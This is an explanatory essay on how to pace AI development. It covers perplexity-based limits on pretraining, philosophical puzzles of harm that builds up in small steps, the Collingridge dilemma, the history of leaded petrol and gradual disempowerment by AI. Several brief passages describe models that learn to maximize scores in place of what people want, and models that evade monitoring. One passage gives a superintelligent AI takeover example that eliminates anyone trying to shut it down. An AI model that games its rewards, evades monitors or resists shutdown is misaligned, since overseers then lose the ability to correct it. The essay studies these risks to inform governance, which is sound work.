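On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a gauge in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens, then

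log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The third column of the table converts each of OpenAI's scores into the constant probability that would give the same score, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
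|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| **Recent models** | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| **A later model** | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| **Expected next** | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

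Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete safety milestone they must reach before exceeding that limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitoring tools that read a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI might produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had set no first limit and no date.

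Nobody has shown that the coin-toss score of 0.69 has anything to do with danger, though it falls within the expected window of 0.68–0.70 and might look like a natural place to draw the line. That line would also move if the test changed. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code, and the same model would score differently on other text.

OpenAI admits this difficulty in comparing companies, along with three other weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And because some text is impossible to predict, perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would be half of all the progress left, but if it were 0.2, it would be a seventh. OpenAI expects smaller and smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger and larger gains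 in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal drops would not mean equal gains in ability.

Companies can at least make their scores comparable if they share a test. Microsoft soon tested its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies' models also divide text into tokens in the same way. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that companies whose models use different tokens might have to measure prediction per byte of text instead.

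A more serious flaw is that the scores miss progress made outside pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For much of that time, models were improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a general index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. It also notes that reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) became important at about the same time.

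Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that pretraining loss, another name for the same measure, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

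| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. If only pretraining were limited, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximize scores instead of doing what people want. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

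Pachocki had already suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two scientists disagree less than the table might imply. He argues that perplexity remains informative after models have mastered ordinary tests. By the time of GPT-4, they had largely done so with the tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, another possible gauge, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to IT之家, so a limit at that level would not have covered them. Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws relied largely on the assumption that scaling up pretraining is the way to make AI more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods.

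Even a perfect gauge would show how far each company had gone, but not where the danger begins. Suppose two companies at 0.76 both believed the threshold was between 0.76 and 0.60. Each drop of 0.01 would carry a 1 in 16 chance of crossing it, so a company would hold back only if it would lose more than 16 times as much in a disaster as it gained from such a drop. Knowing each other's scores would help the companies enforce an agreement, but it would not narrow the range where the threshold might lie.

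Pachocki hopes that the first limit will lead to a series of them. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups that also had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one. But those groups knew exactly where the final threshold was.

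## Harm that builds up in small steps

A technology can also become dangerous gradually, with no threshold. Air pollution, for example, gets worse a little at a time, and no single car or factory turns clean air into dirty air. People can go too far with a technology that does harm this way even if they know exactly what each step will lead to and have no rivals.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week, he can either leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. At the start of each week he may try other settings before the dial returns to where it was, so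 he knows how the high ones feel.

After 1,000 turns, which would take about 19 years, he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to switch the device off. He should clearly stop before then, but no setting stands out as the right one. If he considers stopping at 300, he will notice that 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000, and at 301 the same is true of 302. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call preferences that run in a circle like this intransitive.

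White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives an everyday version. He passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train, and one doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account. This is true however many he has already eaten, but if he ate one every time he walked past, he would regret it.

Harm can build up this way without rivalry or uncertainty. The self-torturer bears all the pain himself, competes with nobody and knows what lies ahead. A company without competitors, or a world government, could go wrong in the same way. Because only one party is involved, this would not be a collective action failure, and the usual remedies for those failures, such as fines and inspections, would not address its cause.

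### Making a plan and keeping it

Quinn himself argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. To find one, he can compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. The philosopher Erik Carlson developed this idea into a rule that the self-torturer should stop at the highest setting on the list that is better than all the lower ones. If 300 is better than every lower setting on the list, and each higher one is worse than some setting before it, he should plan to stop at 300.

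When the self-torturer reaches 300, however, 301 still feels no different, and moving up to it would still earn him $10,000. Quinn thought the plan remains binding as long as the self-torturer correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it, because he has learned nothing new since. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, argued that someone who breaks the plan at 300 has little reason to think he would keep a later one. He should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

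In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this. Suppose someone plans to stop at setting 25 but changes her mind and stops at 26. She has more money than she planned, and her pain feels the same, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. A rational person also knows that setting 1,000 is unacceptable, so she has good reason to expect to stop before then.

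White objects instead that many people never make a plan. Someone who assumes he will stop in time and then turns the dial all the way to 1,000 has plainly made a mistake, even though he has not broken any resolution. White therefore proposes that the self-torturer should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. If no reasonable plan would have gone beyond 300, he should not move to 301, whether or not he ever made a plan.

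White limits this rule to people who could have foreseen their choices well enough to plan for them, and who have met no relevant surprises since. The rule is therefore more useful for coal power than for AI. Governments have known for decades roughly what building one coal power station after another does to the climate, but a government considering a new AI system could hardly have planned for it five years earlier, when nobody knew what such a system would be able to do.

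### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer can go wrong overall without making a mistake at any particular step. They compare him to someone writing a book. The author could stop to read any single newspaper article and still finish the book, but an author who always reads one more will never finish. They call writing a book a vague project because it requires many hours of work, but no particular hour is essential.

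According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, living a life mostly free of pain and making enough money are also vague projects. The self-torturer has to succeed at both, so he must stop at some acceptable setting, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular one. Because avoiding pain is one of his projects, he may also refuse $10,000 for a step he cannot feel, even though taking the money looks better at that moment.

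Tenenbaum and Raffman support this with the case of Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by too little for him to notice. Accepting seems reasonable, even if his pain already matches a setting at which the self-torturer should have stopped. They conclude that a step can be fine on its own and still belong to a series that nobody should complete.

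White replies that they do not explain when a person may use this kind of permission. If a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation and the authorities advise people to leave, an author should not stay in the office to work on an article that could easily wait, even though writing is also a vague project. An obvious rule to exclude this case is that people should not give up a large benefit for no real gain. White argues that this rule would also require the self-torturer to keep taking the money.

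The blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) questions whether people care only about whether their lives count as "relatively pain-free". Suppose a life clearly counts as relatively pain-free up to 19 units of pain and clearly does not from 25. If only that description mattered, going from 19 to 25 would be worse than going from 0 to 19, although it adds far less pain. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fails for the self-torturer. The sorites is the ancient puzzle of how removing every grain from a heap of sand can destroy the heap when removing any one grain never seems to.

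Even if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, their answer would give a regulator limited help. It allows the regulator to refuse the next step but does not require the refusal, so someone who wants to continue can always argue for stopping one step later.

### Differences too small to feel

Other philosophers deny that every step is harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) imagined the self-torturer trying the settings many times in different orders and describing each one. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time. At the next, the figures might be 96% and 4%. He could not feel the difference in a single comparison, but the record would give him evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, since otherwise he would describe 0 and 1,000 in the same words.

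Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) went further and argued that the original story contradicts itself if no step causes a perceptible increase in pain. They also considered a version in which each step does hurt slightly more. When two options are very similar in one respect, people tend to ignore the difference, so they disregard the small increase in pain and decide based on the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore argued that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where this shortcut leads.

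Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about how he would describe a setting on other occasions. They also give an example in which every cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and has the same small chance of causing cancer. Each choice is the same, so a smoker who weighs the pleasure against the risk should either never smoke or always smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly rational.

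The smoker has no reason to stop partway, but only because nothing changes from one cigarette to the next. The planner in the earlier example faced a 0.1% chance of disaster at every step and did stop partway, because each step added to the benefits that a disaster would destroy.

For most technologies, Arntzenius and McCarthy's approach is more useful than it may be for the self-torturer. A regulator can use air quality measurements or death records to detect harm that no victim would notice, instead of relying on how one person feels from week to week.

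### When the puzzle dissolves

Suppose the self-torturer can put a dollar value on the lifelong pain that each turn adds, and that this value rises steadily. The first turn does $20 worth of harm, the second $40, and the thousandth $20,000. Each turn still pays $10,000.

| Setting | Money received | Harm from the last turn | Total harm | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **250** | $2.5 million | $5,000 | $0.63 million | $1.87 million |
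| **500** | $5 million | $10,000 | $2.51 million | $2.50 million |
| **750** | $7.5 million | $15,000 | $5.63 million | $1.87 million |
| **1,000** | $10 million | $20,000 | $10.01 million | −$0.01 million |

He should stop at about turn 500, since every later turn does more harm than it is worth. Turn 501 costs him only $20 more than it pays, and going ten turns too far costs him only $1,100 out of nearly $2.5 million, which may be why the right place to stop is so hard to see. But if he treats each turn as harmless because he cannot feel its effect, he will go on to turn 1,000 and lose the whole gain.

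In general, let *V*(*n*) be the overall value of being at setting *n*. Then

*V*(*n*) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(*n*) − *V*(*n* − 1)].

Each bracket is the value of one step. If every step is an improvement, the sum is positive, so the whole series is an improvement. A series that makes things worse must therefore include at least one harmful step. *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* makes the same argument with averages. If a hundred increases in pain are together not worth the money, then the average increase is not worth its share of the money.

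There is therefore no puzzle if people count every harm in full and values add up in this way, because approving each step is then consistent with approving the series. This holds even when the steps affect one another. If a second chemical is dangerous only when combined with a first, the harm is counted in the step that adds the second.

Someone can still reject the premise that a single number represents how good each setting is. The arithmetic also has the uncomfortable implication that if Barry's pain already matched setting 600, he would have to turn down $10,000 for an increase he could not feel. That is less strange if the increase lasts for the rest of his life, but Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that he may take the money.

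### Many people, each doing almost nothing

When many people each do a small amount of harm, each can say that their own part makes no difference. In *Thought experiment 11*, Edmonds (2025) gives the example of a garden with a keep-off-the-grass sign. One person who crosses the grass at night does no visible damage, but if everyone did the same, they would ruin the garden.

Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim wired to a device like the self-torturer's. At first, each torturer turned up one victim's device a thousand times, leaving that victim in severe pain. Then the torturers changed their method, and each pressed a button that turned up all thousand devices by one step. The victims suffered exactly as much as before, but no torturer made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

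McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, finds it obvious that each traditional torturer, who gives one victim a thousand shocks, acts wrongly even though each shock is imperceptible. Parfit believed that the "harmless torturers", who each give one such shock to each of a thousand victims, act wrongly too. He considered it a mistake in "moral mathematics" to ignore effects because nobody can perceive them, and he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If small amounts of pain add up, spreading the shocks should not ease any torturer's conscience, because giving a thousand victims a thousandth of the pain each causes as much pain as torturing one victim alone.

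Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals with harms too small for anyone to notice better than Parfit's account does. Suppose a factory's smoke raises the risk of death by one in a million for each of ten million people. None of them would notice the added risk, but the smoke can be expected to kill ten of them.

Shelly Kagan extended this way of thinking to ordinary choices in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order for a new crate, so a customer who does not know which one it is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens, or one death on average. Kagan thought that every case of collective harm has triggers like this, even cases like Parfit's. A victim who reports no pain at the start and severe pain at the end must change his answer at some point, so some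 turn must have made a difference.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2012 that the victim's answer could change without any change in how he feels. The line between discomfort and pain may be vague, so no single turn moves him from one to the other. If so, Kagan has not shown that each contributor has even a small chance of making things worse. Nefsky later argued that a person can help bring about a result even when it does not depend on that person alone.

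Kagan's argument fits harms that come in whole units, such as deaths from polluted air. One more tonne of smoke may kill nobody, but it has some chance of killing someone. Nefsky's objection is stronger for harms like the loss of trust in news, where it is unclear what one more fake video would trigger. A regulator could still often measure trust on a scale and count small declines, as Arntzenius and McCarthy did with pain.

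In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to groups. She argued that a group can ruin its environment even when its members agree completely about what they want. People usually blame environmental damage on conflicts of interest, as in Hardin's pasture, where each herdsman gains at the others' expense. In Andreou's account, a united community may reasonably accept an unnoticeable increase in pollution for one more convenience, and keep doing so until the damage outweighs all the conveniences.

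If Andreou is right, a tax that makes each person pay for the harm they do to others may not be enough. The officials who set the tax could treat each small increase in pollution as harmless, just as the self-torturer does with pain. They would need to base the tax on the harm done by the whole series of increases, or set a limit on total pollution in advance.

### One system or the whole series

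Governments often handle uncertain dangers with a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes a well-known version from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States. That version calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. A regulator cannot ban everything that carries some risk, so many versions apply only if the harm is serious enough and likely enough.

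Johanna Thoma (2022) points out in *Time for caution* that risks large enough to trigger the precautionary principle typically accumulate over time. If the principle is applied to one decision at a time, it may never be triggered. To be useful, it has to govern a whole series of decisions.

Suppose a regulator rejects anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new AI system carries an independent 0.1% risk. The regulator's decision depends on how many systems it considers together.

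| What the regulator considers | Total risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | 0.1% | Approve |
| **Five systems** | 0.5% | Approve |
| **Twenty systems** | 2.0% | Reject |
| **A hundred systems** | 9.5% | Reject |

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to AI in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the risk of human extinction and may bring large benefits, for instance in medicine or public services. A government that judges the systems one at a time is therefore likely to approve all of them. If it applied the same principle to the whole series, it would probably choose caution.

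The precautionary principle does not specify how many decisions to consider together, so two governments could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to approve an AI system. Vredenburgh notes that a government cannot solve this by choosing the option recommended for every number of decisions, because the recommendation changes with the number. She expects culture and politics to determine how many decisions are considered together, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic that politicians will look far enough ahead.

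Judging each risk alone can lead to absurd results. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes a driver who ignores any risk as small as driving one mile without a seatbelt. This driver would wear a seatbelt if asked to decide once for a 500-mile journey, but not if asked again at the start of every mile. The essay recommends setting a policy based on the total risk, and puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100.

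Thoma argues that even precautionary principles that apply over time invite delay, partly because their thresholds are vague. If nobody can say exactly when the total risk becomes too high, no single system seems to cross the line. People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. In the table's example, a regulator that has approved ten systems without an accident has used up almost all of its 1%. But the danger from those ten may now be over, and the eleventh is no riskier than the first. If the regulator starts counting again from zero after each success, it will approve every system.

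Stefánsson (2018) proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that the problem affects a wide class of precautionary rules. He considered regulators who will accept some increase in the chance of a catastrophe in return for a large enough ordinary benefit. If such a regulator sets a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe, there can be chemicals that it would approve one by one but reject as a set. This can happen even if the chemicals do not interact. To avoid it, the regulator would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone might ever want to use, which is impossible.

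A regulator could instead ignore small differences in risk. Stefánsson showed that this leads to intransitive preferences like the self-torturer's. The regulator may accept each move to a slightly riskier policy, yet firmly prefer the first policy to the last.

Stefánsson's proofs require only judgments about which outcomes are more likely, not exact probabilities. A regulator could avoid their conclusions by refusing to accept any extra risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, but he and many defenders of the principle consider this too extreme to take seriously.

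Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the conflict because it gives the risk from each step its full weight, instead of treating a 0.1% risk as acceptable because it is below 1%. If a catastrophe would do 5,000 times as much harm as one AI system does good, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe carries an expected harm five times the system's benefit, and the regulator should reject even the first system. But the regulator needs at least rough estimates of the risk and the harm, and people often turn to the precautionary principle because they lack them.

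A regulator without good figures could still set a total allowance for the whole series and subtract each approval from it. This resembles Quinn's advice to choose a stopping point in advance. But companies would then have a reason to race for approval before the allowance ran out, unless the regulator divided it among them first.

### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

In the table, each system adds to the chance of a single catastrophe, but the damage AI systems do could also build up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk decisive if it comes from a sudden, large event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over factories and power supplies and eliminates anyone who might turn it off. The paper calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions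 gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with fabricated material, and hackers can break into many household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

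The scenario shows how the harms could combine, but it is not evidence that they will. Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability, and she says researchers still need to test such ideas with simulations and historical data. The scenario's final shock, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we cannot tell how much of the collapse the earlier damage caused.

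One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread fast, but because the world largely recovered, it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible.

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of the most advanced AI. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, because a regulator that looks only at the most advanced systems would miss damage done by many ordinary ones.

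Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules, even as the system grew more fragile. After the crisis, central banks began relying on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop similar ways of measuring how vulnerable societies are to AI.

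## Evidence that arrives after people depend on the technology

Better measurements of harm help only if people can still act on them. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that they often cannot. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Researchers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

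*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but too much depended on cars for anyone to change them quickly.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure.

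Suppose a country is choosing a new fuel that has a 10% chance of being harmful. Any harm would become clear after 20 years, and continuing to use the fuel would then do 60 units of damage. If switching to another fuel costs 20 units at that point, the country switches and saves 40. If the country depends on the fuel so heavily that switching costs 80, it does better to keep using the fuel and accept the damage. When the country first chooses the fuel, keeping the later cost of switching at 20 rather than 80 is therefore worth 10% of 40, or 4 units.

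Croy objects that nobody can follow Collingridge's advice without some ability to predict. In the example, flexibility is worth only 0.4 if the chance of harm is 1%, but 20 if the chance is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the chance of harm can't tell how much flexibility is worth. Croy suggests developing a varied set of technologies early and making sure at least some are easy to reverse.

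The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already know what an engine's exhaust gases do, even though the engine itself may work on a new principle. Industrial democracies have controlled many such risks, usually after letting them grow for a while. That approach works only if nature can still recover once the controls are in place.

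### How a technology becomes hard to give up

Economists and historians use the term lock-in when abandoning a technology has become very costly because much else depends on it. One cause is money already spent. An existing refinery only has to earn more than it costs to run, while a replacement also has to earn back the cost of building it. A worse technology that is already in place can therefore stay in use even when a better one is available.

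Another cause is that technologies come to depend on each other. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Once tracks, wagons and workshops all fit the same gauge, a railway that changes gauge has to replace everything at once or cut itself off from its neighbours.

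Alternatives to the technology can also disappear. Companies stop investing in them, engineers stop learning about them, and a later generation may not know they existed.

Finally, the people who earn their living from a technology organise to defend it, which can keep a harmful technology in use even when switching would be cheap for society as a whole. In the fuel example, suppose three companies bear 15 of the 20 that switching costs, while the damage of 60 is spread over millions of people. Olson's theory predicts that the companies will lobby hard and meet little opposing lobbying from the people harmed.

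### Leaded petrol

All four causes helped to keep lead in petrol for most of a century. In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) was selling fewer cars than Ford. Its powerful new engine suffered from knock, caused by petrol igniting too early. GM's chemist Thomas Midgley, who later invented the CFCs that the ozone treaty phased out, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knock.

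Alcohol also prevented knock. In October 1921 Midgley drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised it to other engineers, although alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that such alternatives would probably have been much less profitable for GM and its partners, the chemical company DuPont and the oil company Standard Oil. In 1924 the three companies created the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

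Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that GM had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

In October 1924 five workers died within about a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. New York banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

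Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Each tankful did too little harm to feel. At a 1925 US Public Health Service conference on leaded petrol, which lasted less than seven hours, Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

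In response to the deaths, Ethyl agreed to suspend sales of leaded petrol while a committee of scientists investigated. Working under great time pressure, the committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. The study was too short to detect a slow harm, but it was enough for sales to resume. The committee also warned that wider use or longer exposure might prove more dangerous and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

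By then the alternative, blending alcohol into petrol, was already disappearing. In April 1925, after GM had started investing in production of the lead additive, Midgley and his boss said that no other known material could prevent engine knock, which contradicted Midgley's published research. Government tests in 1933 found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the report. Ethyl, which sold the lead additive, refused to supply it to dealers who sold alcohol blends. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. When an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had studied it before.

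Widespread use also hid the evidence of harm. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless. When critics said that the second group had been exposed too, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. Patterson and his colleagues used ice cores and other samples uncontaminated by modern industry, and found that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors had. He soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

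### How leaded petrol ended

The industry's interests split before the government acted on lead. GM sold Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 GM announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to comply with a new air pollution law. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so GM now needed unleaded petrol.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that someone might invent a catalytic converter that tolerated lead, so in 1973 it also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued. An industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. A panel of a federal appeals court struck down the rules, but in 1976 the full court restored them, ruling that regulators could act before harm occurred.

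As the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50% between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study of the lead in milk teeth collected from more than 2,000 children. It linked higher lead levels to an average loss of about 5 IQ points.

The industry dismissed 5 points as small. If the average is 100 and scores follow the usual bell curve, 2.3% of children score below 70 and 2.3% score above 130. Lowering every score by 5 points roughly doubles the first group, to 4.8%, and cuts the second to 1.0%, but nobody could tell which children had dropped below 70 because of lead.

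Other countries took much longer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a worldwide campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when 117 countries still used it. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the campaign had to invest in refinery upgrades and overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after the first warning.

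UNEP estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. These figures are much less certain than the fall in blood lead. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a 2010 study, which mainly counted better health, lower medical costs and less crime. Lead's effect on crime is especially hard to measure.

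This history comes partly from Needleman, one of the scientists the industry attacked. It also appears in a series that the European Environment Agency compiled mostly from cases where people ignored early warnings, so the series can't show how often such warnings are right.

The events still fit Collingridge's dilemma less well than they seem to. Collingridge listed lead in petrol among the problems that nobody could have foreseen in 1908, but scientists foresaw it in 1922, when replacing the additive would have been easy. They lacked proof, and the companies persuaded the government that the critics had to supply it. The dilemma explains why change became slow later, but Olson's theory better explains why the wrong choice won at the start, when a few companies expected large profits and the harm would be spread across the public.

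Leaded petrol was also a collective action failure for the public. A driver who refused to buy it would have lost engine performance and still breathed the lead from everyone else's cars.

### Losing the means to change course

Leaded petrol ended because people outside the lead industry still had power over it. Senators held hearings, officials wrote rules and judges upheld them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly take such power away from people, even without a sudden leap in ability or any AI system plotting to seize control.

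Kulveit and colleagues say that people influence large institutions both deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and by being needed. Companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests completely. The researchers think that being needed may matter more than deliberate action, and that its importance is easy to miss because institutions in every society so far have needed people.

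Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A general strike that halves work costs it 40% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of this income and work provides only 10%, the same strike costs 5%. Rebellion could also become less effective. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with autonomous weapons might not need their consent, and automated surveillance could help it stop protests before they grow.

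Culture might change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers' communities tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can become. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a destructive ideology could survive without human followers.

Competition drives this process, as it does the race between developers. A company that insists on human managers could lose to rivals whose AI systems decide faster, and armies face similar pressure. Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. For example, a state could tax AI profits and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. They would still have an income, but they would rely on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

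This goes further than ordinary lock-in, such as the fuel example, where a country can switch by paying the cost. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, most people might want to use less AI but have no way to make companies and governments respond. They suggest tracking how much influence people still have, for instance through the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

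Their main historical evidence comes from states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not affect every country the same way. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, so a country's existing institutions may matter as much as the source of its revenue.

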